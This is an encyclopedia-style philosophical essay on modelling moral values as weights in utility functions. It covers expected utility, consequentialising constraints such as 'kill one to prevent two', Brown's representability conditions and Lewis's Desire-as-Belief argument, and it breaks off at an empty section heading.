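# Representing moral values as weights in decision-theoretic utility functions

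## Utility, desirability and what a moral weight is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it makes sense for her to choose. In its orthodox form, expected utility theory, every outcome gets a number, its utility, and a rational agent picks an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other. The number has to cover everything the agent cares about at once: money, comfort, her children's health. If she also cares about acting rightly, that has to go into the number too, and with some definite strength, because otherwise there is no fact about whether it wins or loses against the money. A moral weight is the factor that sets this strength. (Writers on animal ethics use the same phrase for how much a creature's welfare counts, which is a different subject.)

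Many moral philosophers distrust representing moral values as weights in a utility function, because maximising utility seems to imply that any wrong act would become right if the gain were large enough. That objection is hard to judge without knowing what the numbers in the function are and where they come from.

### Preference and expected utility

Utility functions are built from preferences. An agent prefers one option to another when she considers it more desirable or choiceworthy. Decision theorists usually assume that she can compare any two options (completeness) and that if she prefers C to B and B to A, she prefers C to A (transitivity). If there are finitely many options, these assumptions are enough to give each one a number so that preferred options get higher numbers, though only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

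Choice under uncertainty needs more than an order. The agent rarely knows which outcome an option will lead to, where an outcome is a way things could turn out, with enough detail to settle everything she cares about. What she has is credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up:

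EU(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(O | A) × U(O)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* applies the formula to a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and a choice of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. If we value death at −100, the full cure at 100 and the partial cure at 90, and treat the partial cure as certain, the formula gives 90 for A and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 for each of B and C. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would do better.

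That verdict depends on the distances between the numbers. If the partial cure is worth −10 instead of 90, the ranking of outcomes stays the same (cure, relief, death), but the gamble becomes the better choice. The distances therefore need to mean something. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived them from preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on the scale, we find the chance of Cardiff that makes her indifferent between a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam and Bangkok for sure. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in utility, or 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

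Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist whenever the agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and two further conditions. One is independence: whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to which is better. The other is continuity, on which no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble with a small enough chance of it. (Anyone who gives a prohibition infinite weight violates continuity.)

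The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary, because the zero and unit of a utility scale are conventions. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok moves to 4 and no choice changes. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility to temperature. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so whether one is "twice as hot" as the other depends on the scale, whereas comparisons between *differences* in temperature come out the same on both.

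### Jeffrey's desirability

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best known among economists, keeps acts, states of the world and outcomes strictly separate. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) treats them all as propositions, which philosophers commonly take to be sets of possible worlds. "It will rain tomorrow" and "I lie to Bob" are both propositions, and the only difference is that the agent can make the second one true. Even wanting an object can be understood as wanting a proposition to be true. Someone who wants tea wants to drink some, and as Schwarz points out, a certificate of ownership for a cup of tea in a locked safe would not satisfy her.

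Jeffrey's measure of how much an agent wants a proposition to be true is its desirability. The philosophers Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), give his formula in roughly this form:

V(A) = sum over i of P(Wᵢ | A) × V(A and Wᵢ)

Here W₁, W₂, ... are possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, and P(Wᵢ | A) is the agent's credence in Wᵢ on the supposition that A is true. The desirability of A is an average over the ways A could be true. Suppose winning the lottery is worth 10 to you if you then travel the world and 0 if you don't, and you are 90% confident that you would travel if you won. Then winning is worth 9. A common explanation is that V measures how welcome the *news* of A would be. It measures what the agent wants, not what she should want, and Bradley and Stefánsson allow that "desiredness" might be the better word.

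Since acts are propositions, the formula applies to them unchanged. Suppose a job applicant is considering lying about her experience. She is 75% confident that the lie would work. Success would be worth 50 to her, and the embarrassment of failure would be worth −30. Leaving morality aside, the lie has desirability 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × (−30) = 30, against 0 for telling the truth. Now suppose that she also minds lying as such. She will have lied whether or not it works, so this lowers the value of both outcomes by the same amount, and the desirability of the lie falls by that amount too.

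Jeffrey's approach makes measurement harder. Ethan Bolker's theorem is the counterpart in Jeffrey's theory to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for lotteries, but it constrains the numbers less. Without further assumptions, the same preferences can fit more than one pairing of credences with desirabilities.

### What an outcome can include

Economists have often defined utility over bundles of goods, which leaves no room for moral concerns. This definition is too narrow even for some choices that don't involve morality. In one of Schwarz's examples, Emily picks a red mug over a blue one more or less at random, and a little later refuses £1 to swap. Her refusal makes no sense if utility attaches only to mugs, because she had just been undecided between them. It does make sense if she also dislikes giving up what is already hers, but then the outcome has to include the fact that she gave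 something up.

Moral features can affect utility in the same way, because an outcome may include the act that led to it, who did it, and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory uses lying as an example. The fact that an act is a lie can be part of every possible outcome of the act, and the agent's own lie can count differently from someone else's. Utility can therefore express agent-relative value, on which the same event ranks differently for different people. Schwarz, on his blog, imagines a moral theory on which, if Alice and Bob danced together, Alice would act rightly and Bob wrongly. A theory might also forbid you to kill ten innocent people even when someone else will otherwise kill eleven.

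So utility need not be welfare. A soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades may be doing what has the highest utility for her. Utility also need not be goodness, in the sense of how well the world goes from an impartial point of view.

If an outcome can include any feature, almost any pattern of choice can be described as maximising some utility function, and the theory rules out almost nothing. Some decision theorists respond by restricting the features that an agent may reasonably distinguish. Others accept the result and treat expected utility as a way to describe agents rather than a standard they could fail to meet. For moral weights, this means that a moral term explains nothing if the modeller can readjust it after every choice.

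### What moves the agent and what she has reason to do

The number could measure either of two quite different things.

On the motivational reading, which Schwarz adopts, utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and "wants" covers everything that moves her, including cravings, terror, moral commitments, her idea of the person she would like to be, and motives she is not aware of. Duty therefore counts as one motive among others, although people ordinarily contrast it with desire. When someone gets up early out of duty despite wanting to stay in bed, duty is the stronger motive. Schwarz uses a single utility rather than separate moral and emotional ones because the agent makes only one choice. She can't take one option on moral grounds and a different one on emotional grounds, so her motives must somehow combine into an overall ranking. He grants that the numerical precision is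 an idealisation.

On the normative reading, a higher utility means there is more reason to bring the outcome about, whether or not the agent desires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty uses utility this way, to represent choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing something. Almost any kind of moral theory could supply those reasons.

The motivational and normative readings can assign different weights to the same person. Someone who believes that she must repay a debt, but hardly feels moved to, has a small moral weight on the motivational reading and possibly a large one on the normative reading. Decision theory alone doesn't imply that she is at fault, because it requires only, roughly, that an agent's choices make sense given her beliefs and aims. Many philosophers follow David Hume in holding that reason puts no limits on the basic aims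 themselves, so that even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, Hume's own example, is not contrary to reason. An agent whose moral weight is close to zero can satisfy every axiom above. If she is at fault, the fault is either moral or a failure of some richer kind of rationality that someone would have to argue for.

### The simplest model

The most straightforward way to give morality a place in a utility function is to split the function in two:

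U = S + k × M

S is an option's value given only the agent's non-moral concerns. M is the moral term, which depends on the moral features or moral status of the act or outcome, and k is the moral weight. This form is ordinary. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a flat-hunter scores a flat 1 for its size, 2 for its central location and −1 for its rent, for a total of 2. Each score could also have a scaling factor for how much that feature matters compared with the others.

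The job applicant's lie gains her 30, so S = 30. If M = −10 for the lie and both terms are 0 for telling the truth, the lie has utility 30 − 10k. That is 20 more than the truth at k = 1 and 20 less at k = 5, and at k = 3 she is indifferent. She lies if k is below 3, and in this model, judging that a lie is wrong and telling it anyway amounts to no more than that.

Only differences in utility between the options affect her choice. Giving her 100 extra units of S whatever she does would not change it. Adding 10 to M for both options, so that the lie scores 0 and the truth scores 10, leaves the gap between them at 30 − 10k. We therefore can't tell from a choice like this one whether she penalises lying or gives credit for honesty.

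The value of k means even less on its own. If M is measured in units twice as large, the lie scores −5 and she lies if k is below 6. If the units are half as large, the lie scores −20 and the threshold drops to 1.5. Neither her character nor any of her choices has changed. k is an exchange rate, the number of units of S that count as much as one unit of M, so "her moral weight is 3" without the units is like "the price is 3" without the currency or the item for sale. As long as k is converted to match the new units, changing them doesn't affect whether k × M outweighs the 30.

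Comparing people is harder still, because the lottery method gives each person their own scale. Ann might give up £500 to avoid telling a certain lie, and Ben only £50. This could be because Ann cares more about honesty or because she cares less about money.

Schwarz introduces scaling factors but immediately drops them, letting each score reflect both how good a feature is and how much it matters. That is fine for a single act, since we can infer only the product of k and M from the agent's choices. A separate k becomes useful when something other than those choices fixes M, such as a moral theory or the agent's own judgements of how wrong various acts are, and the same k has to apply to all of them. Suppose that breaking a certain promise has M = −20. An agent with k = 3 who would lie for anything over 30 should require 60 to break the promise. If she breaks it for 40, then either −20 is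 not an accurate measure of how wrong she thinks it is or no single k fits her choices. The model can therefore be false of someone, which answers the earlier worry about vacuity as long as M is fixed independently of those choices.

Even then, multiplying M by a constant k is a substantive assumption, because it means that an act that is twice as wrong counts twice as much against the gains. Utility has to rise with choiceworthiness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty, an outcome that is twice as choiceworthy need not have twice the utility. The same reasoning applies to wrongness.

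The equation also leaves M undefined. M could count the rules that an act breaks, measure how wrong the act is according to some moral theory, or record only whether it is permissible. The equation doesn't specify where k comes from either. Believing that lying is wrong may be enough to give k a value, or the agent may also need a desire to act rightly, with its own strength.

Adding the weights together commits the agent to minding a lie equally whatever else is going on, so a sum can't represent someone who minds lying more when she profits by it. Sums also make it easy to count the same thing twice. Schwarz's flat-hunter compares a small, central flat with a larger one in the suburbs. When she scores location once, the suburban flat gets 0 and the central flat −2. When she adds separate scores for the short commute and for getting up later, the central flat gets 0 and the suburban flat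 −2, although nothing about either flat has changed. Anyone who scores one act as a lie, as a deception and as a breach of trust may be making the same mistake.

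## Writing a moral theory as a utility function

In the model U = S + k × M, a moral theory is the obvious source for the moral term M. But on many moral theories the right act is not always the one that produces the most moral value, so it is unclear what a moral agent could be maximising. The philosopher David Lewis faced this difficulty because he held that rational agents maximise expected value, but rejected consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act's rightness depends on how good its outcome is, as "all wrong as everyday ethics". In *What Would Lewis Do?*, Daniel Nolan (2021) asks how Lewis could hold both views.

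Nolan assumes that someone can be both good and rational. Since she is rational, she maximises something. If consequentialism is false, this can't be moral value, because the act that would produce the most of it is sometimes wrong. Nolan guesses that Lewis would have condemned someone who stole so much from friends and family that they ended up homeless, even if the charity she gave the money to did more good with it than the theft did harm. A good person wouldn't do this. So she must judge her options by moral criteria, but not by how much moral value they would bring about, and Nolan finds this combination strange, though not inconsistent. It is easier for a consequentialist, whose utilities can rank the morally best outcome highest and leave the rest to taste. Even a saint, Nolan says, may prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate.

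One response to the puzzle is to deny that anyone can be fully moral and fully rational at once. Another appeals to moral dilemmas, situations in which every option is wrong. Lewis took these seriously, and if ordinary life is full of them, nobody is fully moral. Nolan sets both responses aside because he finds no sign that Lewis thought morality and rationality conflict, and because the puzzle still arises whenever one act is clearly right.

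He is more sympathetic to the idea that duties explain utilities rather than the reverse. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to climb a hill and plant a flag. The soldier wants to follow orders and believes these are her orders, so planting the flag has the highest expected utility for her, although she never cared about flags on hills. Someone who recognises a duty to give $100 to charity, and who wants to do her duty, can maximise utility in the same way. The duty need not depend on the value of anything. Lewis also thought that consequences override duties when the stakes are high enough, and Nolan says that the natural way to model this is to give weight to the agent's keeping her promises and doing her duty, alongside life, liberty and happiness. Her promises then outweigh the other considerations in everyday choices, but not when lives are at stake in a catastrophe.

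This answer fits badly with Lewis's account of value, on which, roughly, something is a value if we would want to want it under ideal conditions. This explains why people pursue what is valuable, but not why they would care about duties that have nothing to do with value. Someone whose desires are just as she wants them to be might ignore such duties whenever they got in the way.

Nolan's preferred reading of Lewis avoids the problem by making some values agent-relative. In letters to Philip Pettit in 1991, Lewis distinguished *pursuing* a value, or trying to have it yourself, from *promoting* it, or trying to make the world contain more of it. If you and I both promote courage, we share an aim, but if we both pursue it, our aims differ because I try to make myself brave and you try to make yourself brave. Keeping one's hands clean is then another value that a person can pursue or promote.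 On this reading, which Nolan admits is hard to be sure of, Lewis was a consequentialist who rejected only the view that all values are the same for everyone.

The agent's own promise-keeping gets a weight in her utility function whether the duty explains the value or the value explains the duty, so the order of explanation matters little for building the function. It does matter whether every moral theory can be written as a utility function.

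### Consequentialising

Philosophers call the general technique consequentialising. You take a theory that isn't consequentialist and look for a ranking of outcomes such that the theory permits an act exactly when no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes a recipe from James Dreier, which is to take whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the fact that a promise was broken becomes a bad consequence. Outcomes must therefore include the act itself as well as what it causes, which decision theory already allows.

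The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates the recipe with a theory on which right acts are those that accord with God's will, and God wills that we keep the Ten Commandments. In the consequentialist counterpart, one outcome outranks another if and only if the agent keeps the commandments in the first but not in the second. Lying is wrong on both theories, but on the original this is because God forbids it, and on the counterpart because a better outcome was available.

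People write moral theories as utility functions for different reasons. Some find it compelling that it is never wrong to bring about the outcome one ought to prefer, and want to keep that idea while avoiding the harsher verdicts of utilitarianism. Dreier wants to show that consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories are two notations for the same views, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar's aim is practical. He needs numbers to apply decision theory to his own non-consequentialist theory. Anyone who wants to put a weight on morality needs numbers for the same reason.

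### Killing one to prevent two

Constraints are the hardest ordinary moral rules to fit into a utility function. Suppose that unless Alice kills one innocent person, Bob will kill two. A constraint against killing forbids Alice from killing that person, even though her refusal leads to more killings.

Following the recipe, we might give every killing a value of −10. Then the outcome in which Alice kills is worth −10 and the outcome in which she refuses is worth −20, so she maximises utility by killing. A larger penalty doesn't change this. At −1,000 per killing, the outcomes are worth −1,000 and −2,000, and she should still kill. Robert Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it treats violations as something to minimise, whoever commits them. A constraint would instead forbid Alice from killing, even when that would reduce the total number of killings.

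The usual repair is to make the penalty agent-relative. In Alice's utility function, a killing by Alice now counts −100 and a killing by anyone else still counts −10. The outcome is worth −100 if she kills and −20 if she refuses, so she refuses. Bob's function puts the larger penalty on his own killings, so the same two killings by Bob count −20 for Alice and −200 for him.

To show that Alice has a reason to rank outcomes this way, apart from getting the desired answer, defenders usually appeal to the special responsibility people have for their own actions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Abe has a reason to give his own promise extra weight, but a bystander does not.

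 The promise is his to keep.

Christopher Howard objects that this misidentifies the reason not to kill. If the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth, you should refuse because of what you would be doing to the sixth, and a preference for not killing anyone yourself seems self-indulgent by comparison. The entry replies that the two explanations are compatible. The victim's value may explain why you ought to prefer not to kill him, and that preference may in turn explain why killing him is wrong. In the utility function, the −100 is the weight given to Alice's killing someone, and respect for the victim can be the reason for that weight.

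The agent-relative penalty does not uphold the constraint against killing when all the killings would be Alice's own. Suppose she knows that unless she kills one person today, a blackmailer will get her to kill two tomorrow. At −100 per killing, killing today is worth −100 and refusing is worth −200, so she should kill today. Someone who thinks the constraint still applies needs a heavier penalty on what Alice does now. If a killing today counts −300 and each later killing counts −100, killing today is worth −300 and refusing is still worth −200, so she should refuse. S. A. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), describes consequentialising as letting value be relative to times as well as to agents.

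Tomorrow the two killings will be the present ones and will count −300 each, while a killing today will count only −100. Alice will then compare −600 with −100 and wish she had killed the one. Expected utility theory allows this when applied to one moment at a time, but because her ranking changes, no single ranking of outcomes represents the constraint throughout her life.

The −300 also works only when the number of killings is small. If Alice would otherwise kill four people tomorrow, refusing is worth −400, so she should kill today. In Schroeder's rough version of an absolute constraint against lying, each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies, which falls outside standard expected utility theory.

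### Which theories fit

Brown proves that some theories can't be consequentialised at all. In his model, a choice situation consists of an agent and a finite set of possible worlds, each of which is the outcome of one of her available acts. A moral theory specifies which of these worlds she may choose. Brown shows that a single complete ranking of worlds reproduces the theory's verdicts if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

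- *Agent neutrality*: which worlds are permissible doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always permissible.
- *Dominance*: if x is permissible and y is wrong in some situation, y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

The proof builds the ranking from pairwise choices, counting y as at least as good as x if y is permissible when they are the only options. Because there are no dilemmas, at least one of any two worlds is permissible in a choice between them, so the ranking is complete. It is also transitive. If it weren't, there would be worlds x, y and z such that y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then only x would be permissible in a choice between x and z, so by dominance z would be wrong whenever x is available, including when all three are. If y were permissible among the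 three, dominance would make z wrong in a choice between y and z, but z is permissible there. So y would also be wrong among the three, and by the same reasoning so would x, leaving nothing permissible and contradicting the ban on dilemmas.

Alice's constraint violates agent neutrality. Given a choice between a world in which only she kills and one in which only Bob does, she ought to choose the second and he ought to choose the first. Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and a person, so that each person can maximise value from her own position. He rejects this as a form of consequentialism because it leaves no single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximise. Many different rankings of the pairs fit the same verdicts, because how Alice's position in one world compares with Bob's in another makes no difference to what either of them should do. This matters for defending consequentialism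 but not for moral weights, because a utility function belongs to one agent, and Alice and Bob can have different ones.

Dilemmas are a more serious obstacle. If a theory forbids every violation of a right, and Alice can't avoid violating one right or another, then everything she could do is wrong. But among finitely many options, at least one always has the highest utility. Martin Peterson has suggested a cyclic ranking, on which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, so that every option has another ranked above it. Numbers can't represent a cycle. Saying that some outcomes are incomparable doesn't help either. Brown argues that an option is one of the best if no available option is better, so a consequentialist has to permit it.

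To see how dominance can fail, consider someone who thinks that we can never compare one person's gains with another's. On her view, an option is wrong only if some alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody. In a version of one of Brown's cases, the options affect two people as follows:

| Option | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 |

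When all three are available, X and Y are permissible, but Z is wrong because X is better for the first person and no worse for the second. If X is unavailable, Y and Z are both permissible. Y's utility would therefore have to be higher than Z's in the first choice and equal to it in the second.

When there are no dilemmas, dominance is equivalent to two conditions that are more familiar in decision theory. Contraction consistency requires that a permissible option remain permissible when other options are removed. Expansion consistency requires that if two options are both permissible, adding more options leaves them either both permissible or both wrong. The theory in the table violates expansion consistency, as do many theories that permit doing less than the best. An etiquette rule against taking the biggest slice of cake violates contraction consistency.

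Brown's conditions concern choices whose outcomes are certain. For choices under risk, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decision-making under uncertainty lists further conditions. The two that matter most here are the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence, and continuity. Suppose a doctor ought to visit a patient if it rains tomorrow and also if it doesn't. She can't affect the weather, so the sure-thing principle implies that she ought to visit him whatever the forecast. Continuity, in the form that applies to permissibility, requires that a wrong act remain wrong if the probabilities change very slightly. Absolute prohibitions are hard to reconcile with either condition.

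If a theory's verdicts satisfy conditions of this kind, then the permissible acts maximise the expected value of some utility function, and that function is more or less unique. The theory need not mention utilities, and its adherents may even deny that outcomes have values, because the function's existence follows mathematically from the pattern of their verdicts.

An older result looks much more permissive. In *Act and value* (1991), Oddie and Milne argue that a value function can represent practically any moral theory. As Brian Hedden explains in *Does MITE Make Right?*, they assume that a theory sorts acts into finitely many categories, such as wrong, permissible and supererogatory (good beyond what duty requires), and at least partly ranks these categories. They prove that for any such theory there is a value function, the same for all agents, that never gives an act in a higher category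 a lower expected value than an act in a lower one.

Whether this is compatible with Brown's view depends largely on what counts as representing a theory. Suppose that giving away half your income is supererogatory and giving nothing is merely permissible. Oddie and Milne's function can correctly assign more value to giving. But on the usual interpretation of expected value, only the options with the highest value are permissible, so giving nothing counts as wrong. Hedden, who credits the point to Erik Carlson, thinks this may be harmless for some purposes but not when the difference between the permissible and the supererogatory matters.

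It is also surprising that Oddie and Milne need only one function for all agents. Brown, however, lets any agent choose between any worlds, which he concedes is unrealistic. If Alice and Bob could never bring about any of the same worlds, agent neutrality excludes nothing, and one ranking works for both.

In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (2010), Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele ask whether decision theory is biased towards consequentialism. They conclude that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of the rivals to consequentialism, but has more difficulty with some variations. It is therefore not exclusively consequentialist, but not necessarily neutral either.

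A Kantian theory can satisfy all the conditions above if it puts a heavy but finite weight on not treating people merely as means. If its duties are absolute, it may violate continuity, and if those duties can conflict, it also allows dilemmas. Versions of virtue ethics differ in a similar way. Ralph Wedgwood has proposed one designed for decision theory. It scores each act on how well it does by each virtue, then combines the scores using a weight for each virtue, as Andy Egan (2023) summarises it in *Comments on Ralph Wedgwood, "Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics"*. Lewis, by contrast, thought that a single virtue could make conflicting demands on someone. If this means that whatever she does is wrong, no set of weights can represent it.

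### Whether the representation explains anything

If a theory doesn't fit, we can always make it fit by describing the options more finely. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, point out that if we build the whole choice situation into the description of each option, no option occurs in two situations. "Z when X is available" and "Z when X is not available" become different options, which removes the conflict in the table. But the ranking is then just a list of verdicts, so we can't use it to judge a new case.

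Dietrich and List propose to represent a theory by its reasons instead. They specify which properties of the options matter in each situation, and which sets of properties outweigh which others. For Alice, the relevant properties might be that she herself would be killing someone and that two people would die, with the first outweighing the second. This format covers theories that no ranking of options can represent. It also distinguishes theories that agree on every verdict but give different reasons, just as rival scientific theories can fit the same observations. It doesn't by itself supply a moral weight, though, because it specifies which sets of properties outweigh others but not by how much.

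Dreier would say that little is at stake between theories that agree on all verdicts, but an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialising counts against this view. A utilitarian and a believer who thinks that God wills us to maximise happiness agree about every act. But if the believer became convinced that God wills us to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that doing so was right, and the utilitarian wouldn't. W. D. Ross similarly objected that even if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad only because it is wrong. A utility function can't settle whether the act is bad because it is wrong or wrong because it is bad, since it contains the same penalty in both cases. Colyvan, Cox and Steele also worry that a model with the right verdicts may lose the motivation for a theory and misrepresent how its adherents think.

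The ranking can do more than restate the theory's verdicts if we test it against independent judgements about what people ought to prefer. Suppose a theory implies that I ought to turn my daughter in to the police, but it seems clear that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. Someone who only wants to reproduce the theory will rank turning her in higher. Douglas Portmore, who defends consequentialising as a way of finding the true theory, would treat this as a conflict and revise either the verdict or the judgement about preference.

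Lazar takes the verdicts his theory gives when the facts are certain, finds utilities that fit them, and uses those utilities to work out what to do when the facts are uncertain. This doesn't require the function to explain anything, so an opaque representation could still be useful.

Cases with certain outcomes don't settle how large the penalty should be, however. In the earlier case where Bob will kill two people, which counts −20 for Alice, any penalty above 20 on her own killing implies that she shouldn't kill to prevent this, so penalties of 100 and 300 fit equally well. Now suppose that she can stop Bob with a manoeuvre that carries a 10% risk of her killing a bystander, and that nobody else will die if she does. The manoeuvre has an expected utility of −10 with a penalty of 100, so she should go ahead, but −30 with a penalty of 300, so she shouldn't. The function can determine what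 she should do here only if the theory includes some judgement about risk, or about how much worse one wrong is than another.

Once it does, the function has consequences that Alice may not have expected. If she judges that 10% is the highest risk she may run to stop Bob, the penalty on her own killing must be 200. But if killings by others still count as −10 each, she ought to kill one person for certain to prevent Bob from killing twenty-one. If she can't accept that, she has to revise her judgement about the risk or give up this way of assigning penalties.

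## Whether beliefs about the good can fix the strength of desires

Alice could work out that her moral theory sets the penalty for killing at 200 and still not care about killing. Something has to turn that number into a motive. The simplest proposal is that belief alone does this, because a rational agent wants a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If so, her beliefs fix her moral weight, and anyone who knew all of them, including the moral ones, could work out how strongly each consideration would move her.

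Lewis tried to prove that this proposal is inconsistent. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) defends a Humean view of motivation, on which only desires move us and beliefs merely tell us how to satisfy them. His anti-Humean opponent imagines that your philosophy department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good. The opponent concludes that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. On his view, you are enthusiastic about having Neiss as a colleague and not about hiring the best candidate, but you desire both outcomes.

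A utility function would contain both desires whichever side is right. The two sides disagree about where the cold desire gets its strength, and about whether a rational person could share all your beliefs about the candidates and still lack that desire.

### Lewis's argument

Lewis states the anti-Humean proposal as the Desire-as-Belief thesis:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Desirability has to run from 0 to 1, like probability, for the two to be comparable. Lewis also begins by assuming that a thing is either good or not. If you are 80% confident that hiring Meane would be good, the desirability of hiring him is 0.8. Lewis took this to be anti-Humean because a rational agent could not have the belief without the desire.

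The argument also uses the standard rule for learning, conditionalisation. When an agent learns E, her new credence in any proposition should be her old credence in it given E. The simpler version of Lewis's argument comes from a second paper, of 1996, and runs as follows:

1. V(A) = P(A is good). This is the thesis.
2. If she learns A, the desirability of A becomes P(A is good | A), because the thesis still applies to her afterwards and she updates by conditionalisation.
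3. Learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. This assumption goes by the name of Invariance.
4. Therefore P(A is good | A) = P(A is good).

Line 4 makes A and "A is good" probabilistically independent. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller takes this to mean that nothing can be evidence for its own goodness. That is false. Suppose John comes to a party only when he is in a good mood, and his good mood makes parties go well. Then his coming to the party is evidence that his coming is good.

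Even where independence does hold, it doesn't last. Take an agent who divides her credence evenly:

| | A is good | A is not good |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A is false | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Her credence that A is good is 0.5, and so is her credence that A is good given A. She then learns that either A is true or A is good. This rules out the bottom right cell and leaves 1/3 in each of the other three, so her credence that A is good rises to 2/3. But A is true in only two of the remaining cells and good in one of those, so her credence that A is good *given A* is still 1/2. The thesis now implies that the desirability of A is 2/3, while lines 2 and 3 imply that it is 1/2. This conflict is avoided only in trivial cases, such as when the agent was certain from the start that A is true or good.

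"A or A is good" is an odd thing to learn, but Piller quotes a more natural example from Lewis's 1988 paper. Stanley has often escaped some pirates' anger by claiming to be an orphan, and Frederic finds out that Stanley isn't one. Frederic now thinks the pirates are more likely to be angry with Stanley. He also thinks it would be better if they were, since Stanley deserves it, and he wants it more. Lewis proved that nobody who satisfies the thesis can change in both ways at once.

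Adding a moral weight doesn't help, because if V(A) = k × P(A is good), then k appears on both sides of line 4 and cancels. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that replacing equality with proportionality, or with near-equality, doesn't save the thesis. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, proved a stronger version of Lewis's second result against the thesis. Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) argued for the conclusion in their title, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

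### Desire and conditional belief

An example from Huw Price, which Piller also discusses, helps show what is wrong with the thesis. Price imagines that he is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha, that money is his only joy, and that he would consider her death next year good if and only if he then inherits a fortune. He will inherit one only if there is no recession. But Agatha would hate to die in a bear market and will try to stay alive through one.

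Suppose the chance of a recession is 1/2, and Agatha's chance of dying is 1/4 in a recession and 3/4 otherwise. Price's credence that her death would be good is then 1/2, the chance of no recession. But her death would be evidence that there is no recession, so the chance of a fortune given her death is 3/4. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of her death is therefore 3/4.

Price therefore proposed that desirability should equal P(A is good | A). This blocks Lewis's argument, since independence no longer follows. Lewis answered that Price's version, on analysis, comes to the following, where G says that something objectively good happens:

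V(A) = P(G | A)

Lewis called this view Desire by Necessity. According to Campbell's (2017) reconstruction of the exchange in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis did not try to refute it. He called it the wrong form of anti-Humeanism because it implies that rational agents who start with the same credences and have the same evidence must also want the same things, and he was targeting a more modest view. This is a large concession, because his proof leaves open the possibility that beliefs about the good fix the strength of every desire a rational agent has, as long as they do so through conditional credences.

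Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, arrives at a similar formula without limiting goodness to two degrees. Let Gᵢ say that the world is good to degree i. Broome's Desire-as-Expectation thesis is

V(A) = sum over i of i × P(Gᵢ | A)

so that a rational agent desires A to the degree that she expects things to be good if A is true. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this and that neither has any need of Lewis's thesis. They differ over what makes a world good to a given degree. For a Humean it is ultimately people's desires, and for an anti-Humean it isn't.

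Lewis may not have described his opponents fairly. According to Campbell's survey of the debate, Ruth Weintraub and Steven Daskal are among the critics who deny that Desire-as-Belief is a plausible form of anti-Humeanism and look for a better one that Lewis's proof doesn't refute. Byrne and Hájek list three responses open to the anti-Humean. She can adopt a version of causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by what an act would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. She can also say that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised agents, or deny that decision theory can express her view at all.

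Piller thinks Lewis's proof must be flawed, because it would rule out far more than anti-Humean ethics. A Humean might think that the best option is whichever one best serves her own aims. If she deliberates well, she will want to take the option she believes is best in this sense. This is also a necessary connection between a belief and a desire, so Lewis's argument would rule it out. The argument would also rule out rational egoism, as well as expected utility theory if someone reflects on it and follows it deliberately.

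### Whether "A is good" is a fixed proposition

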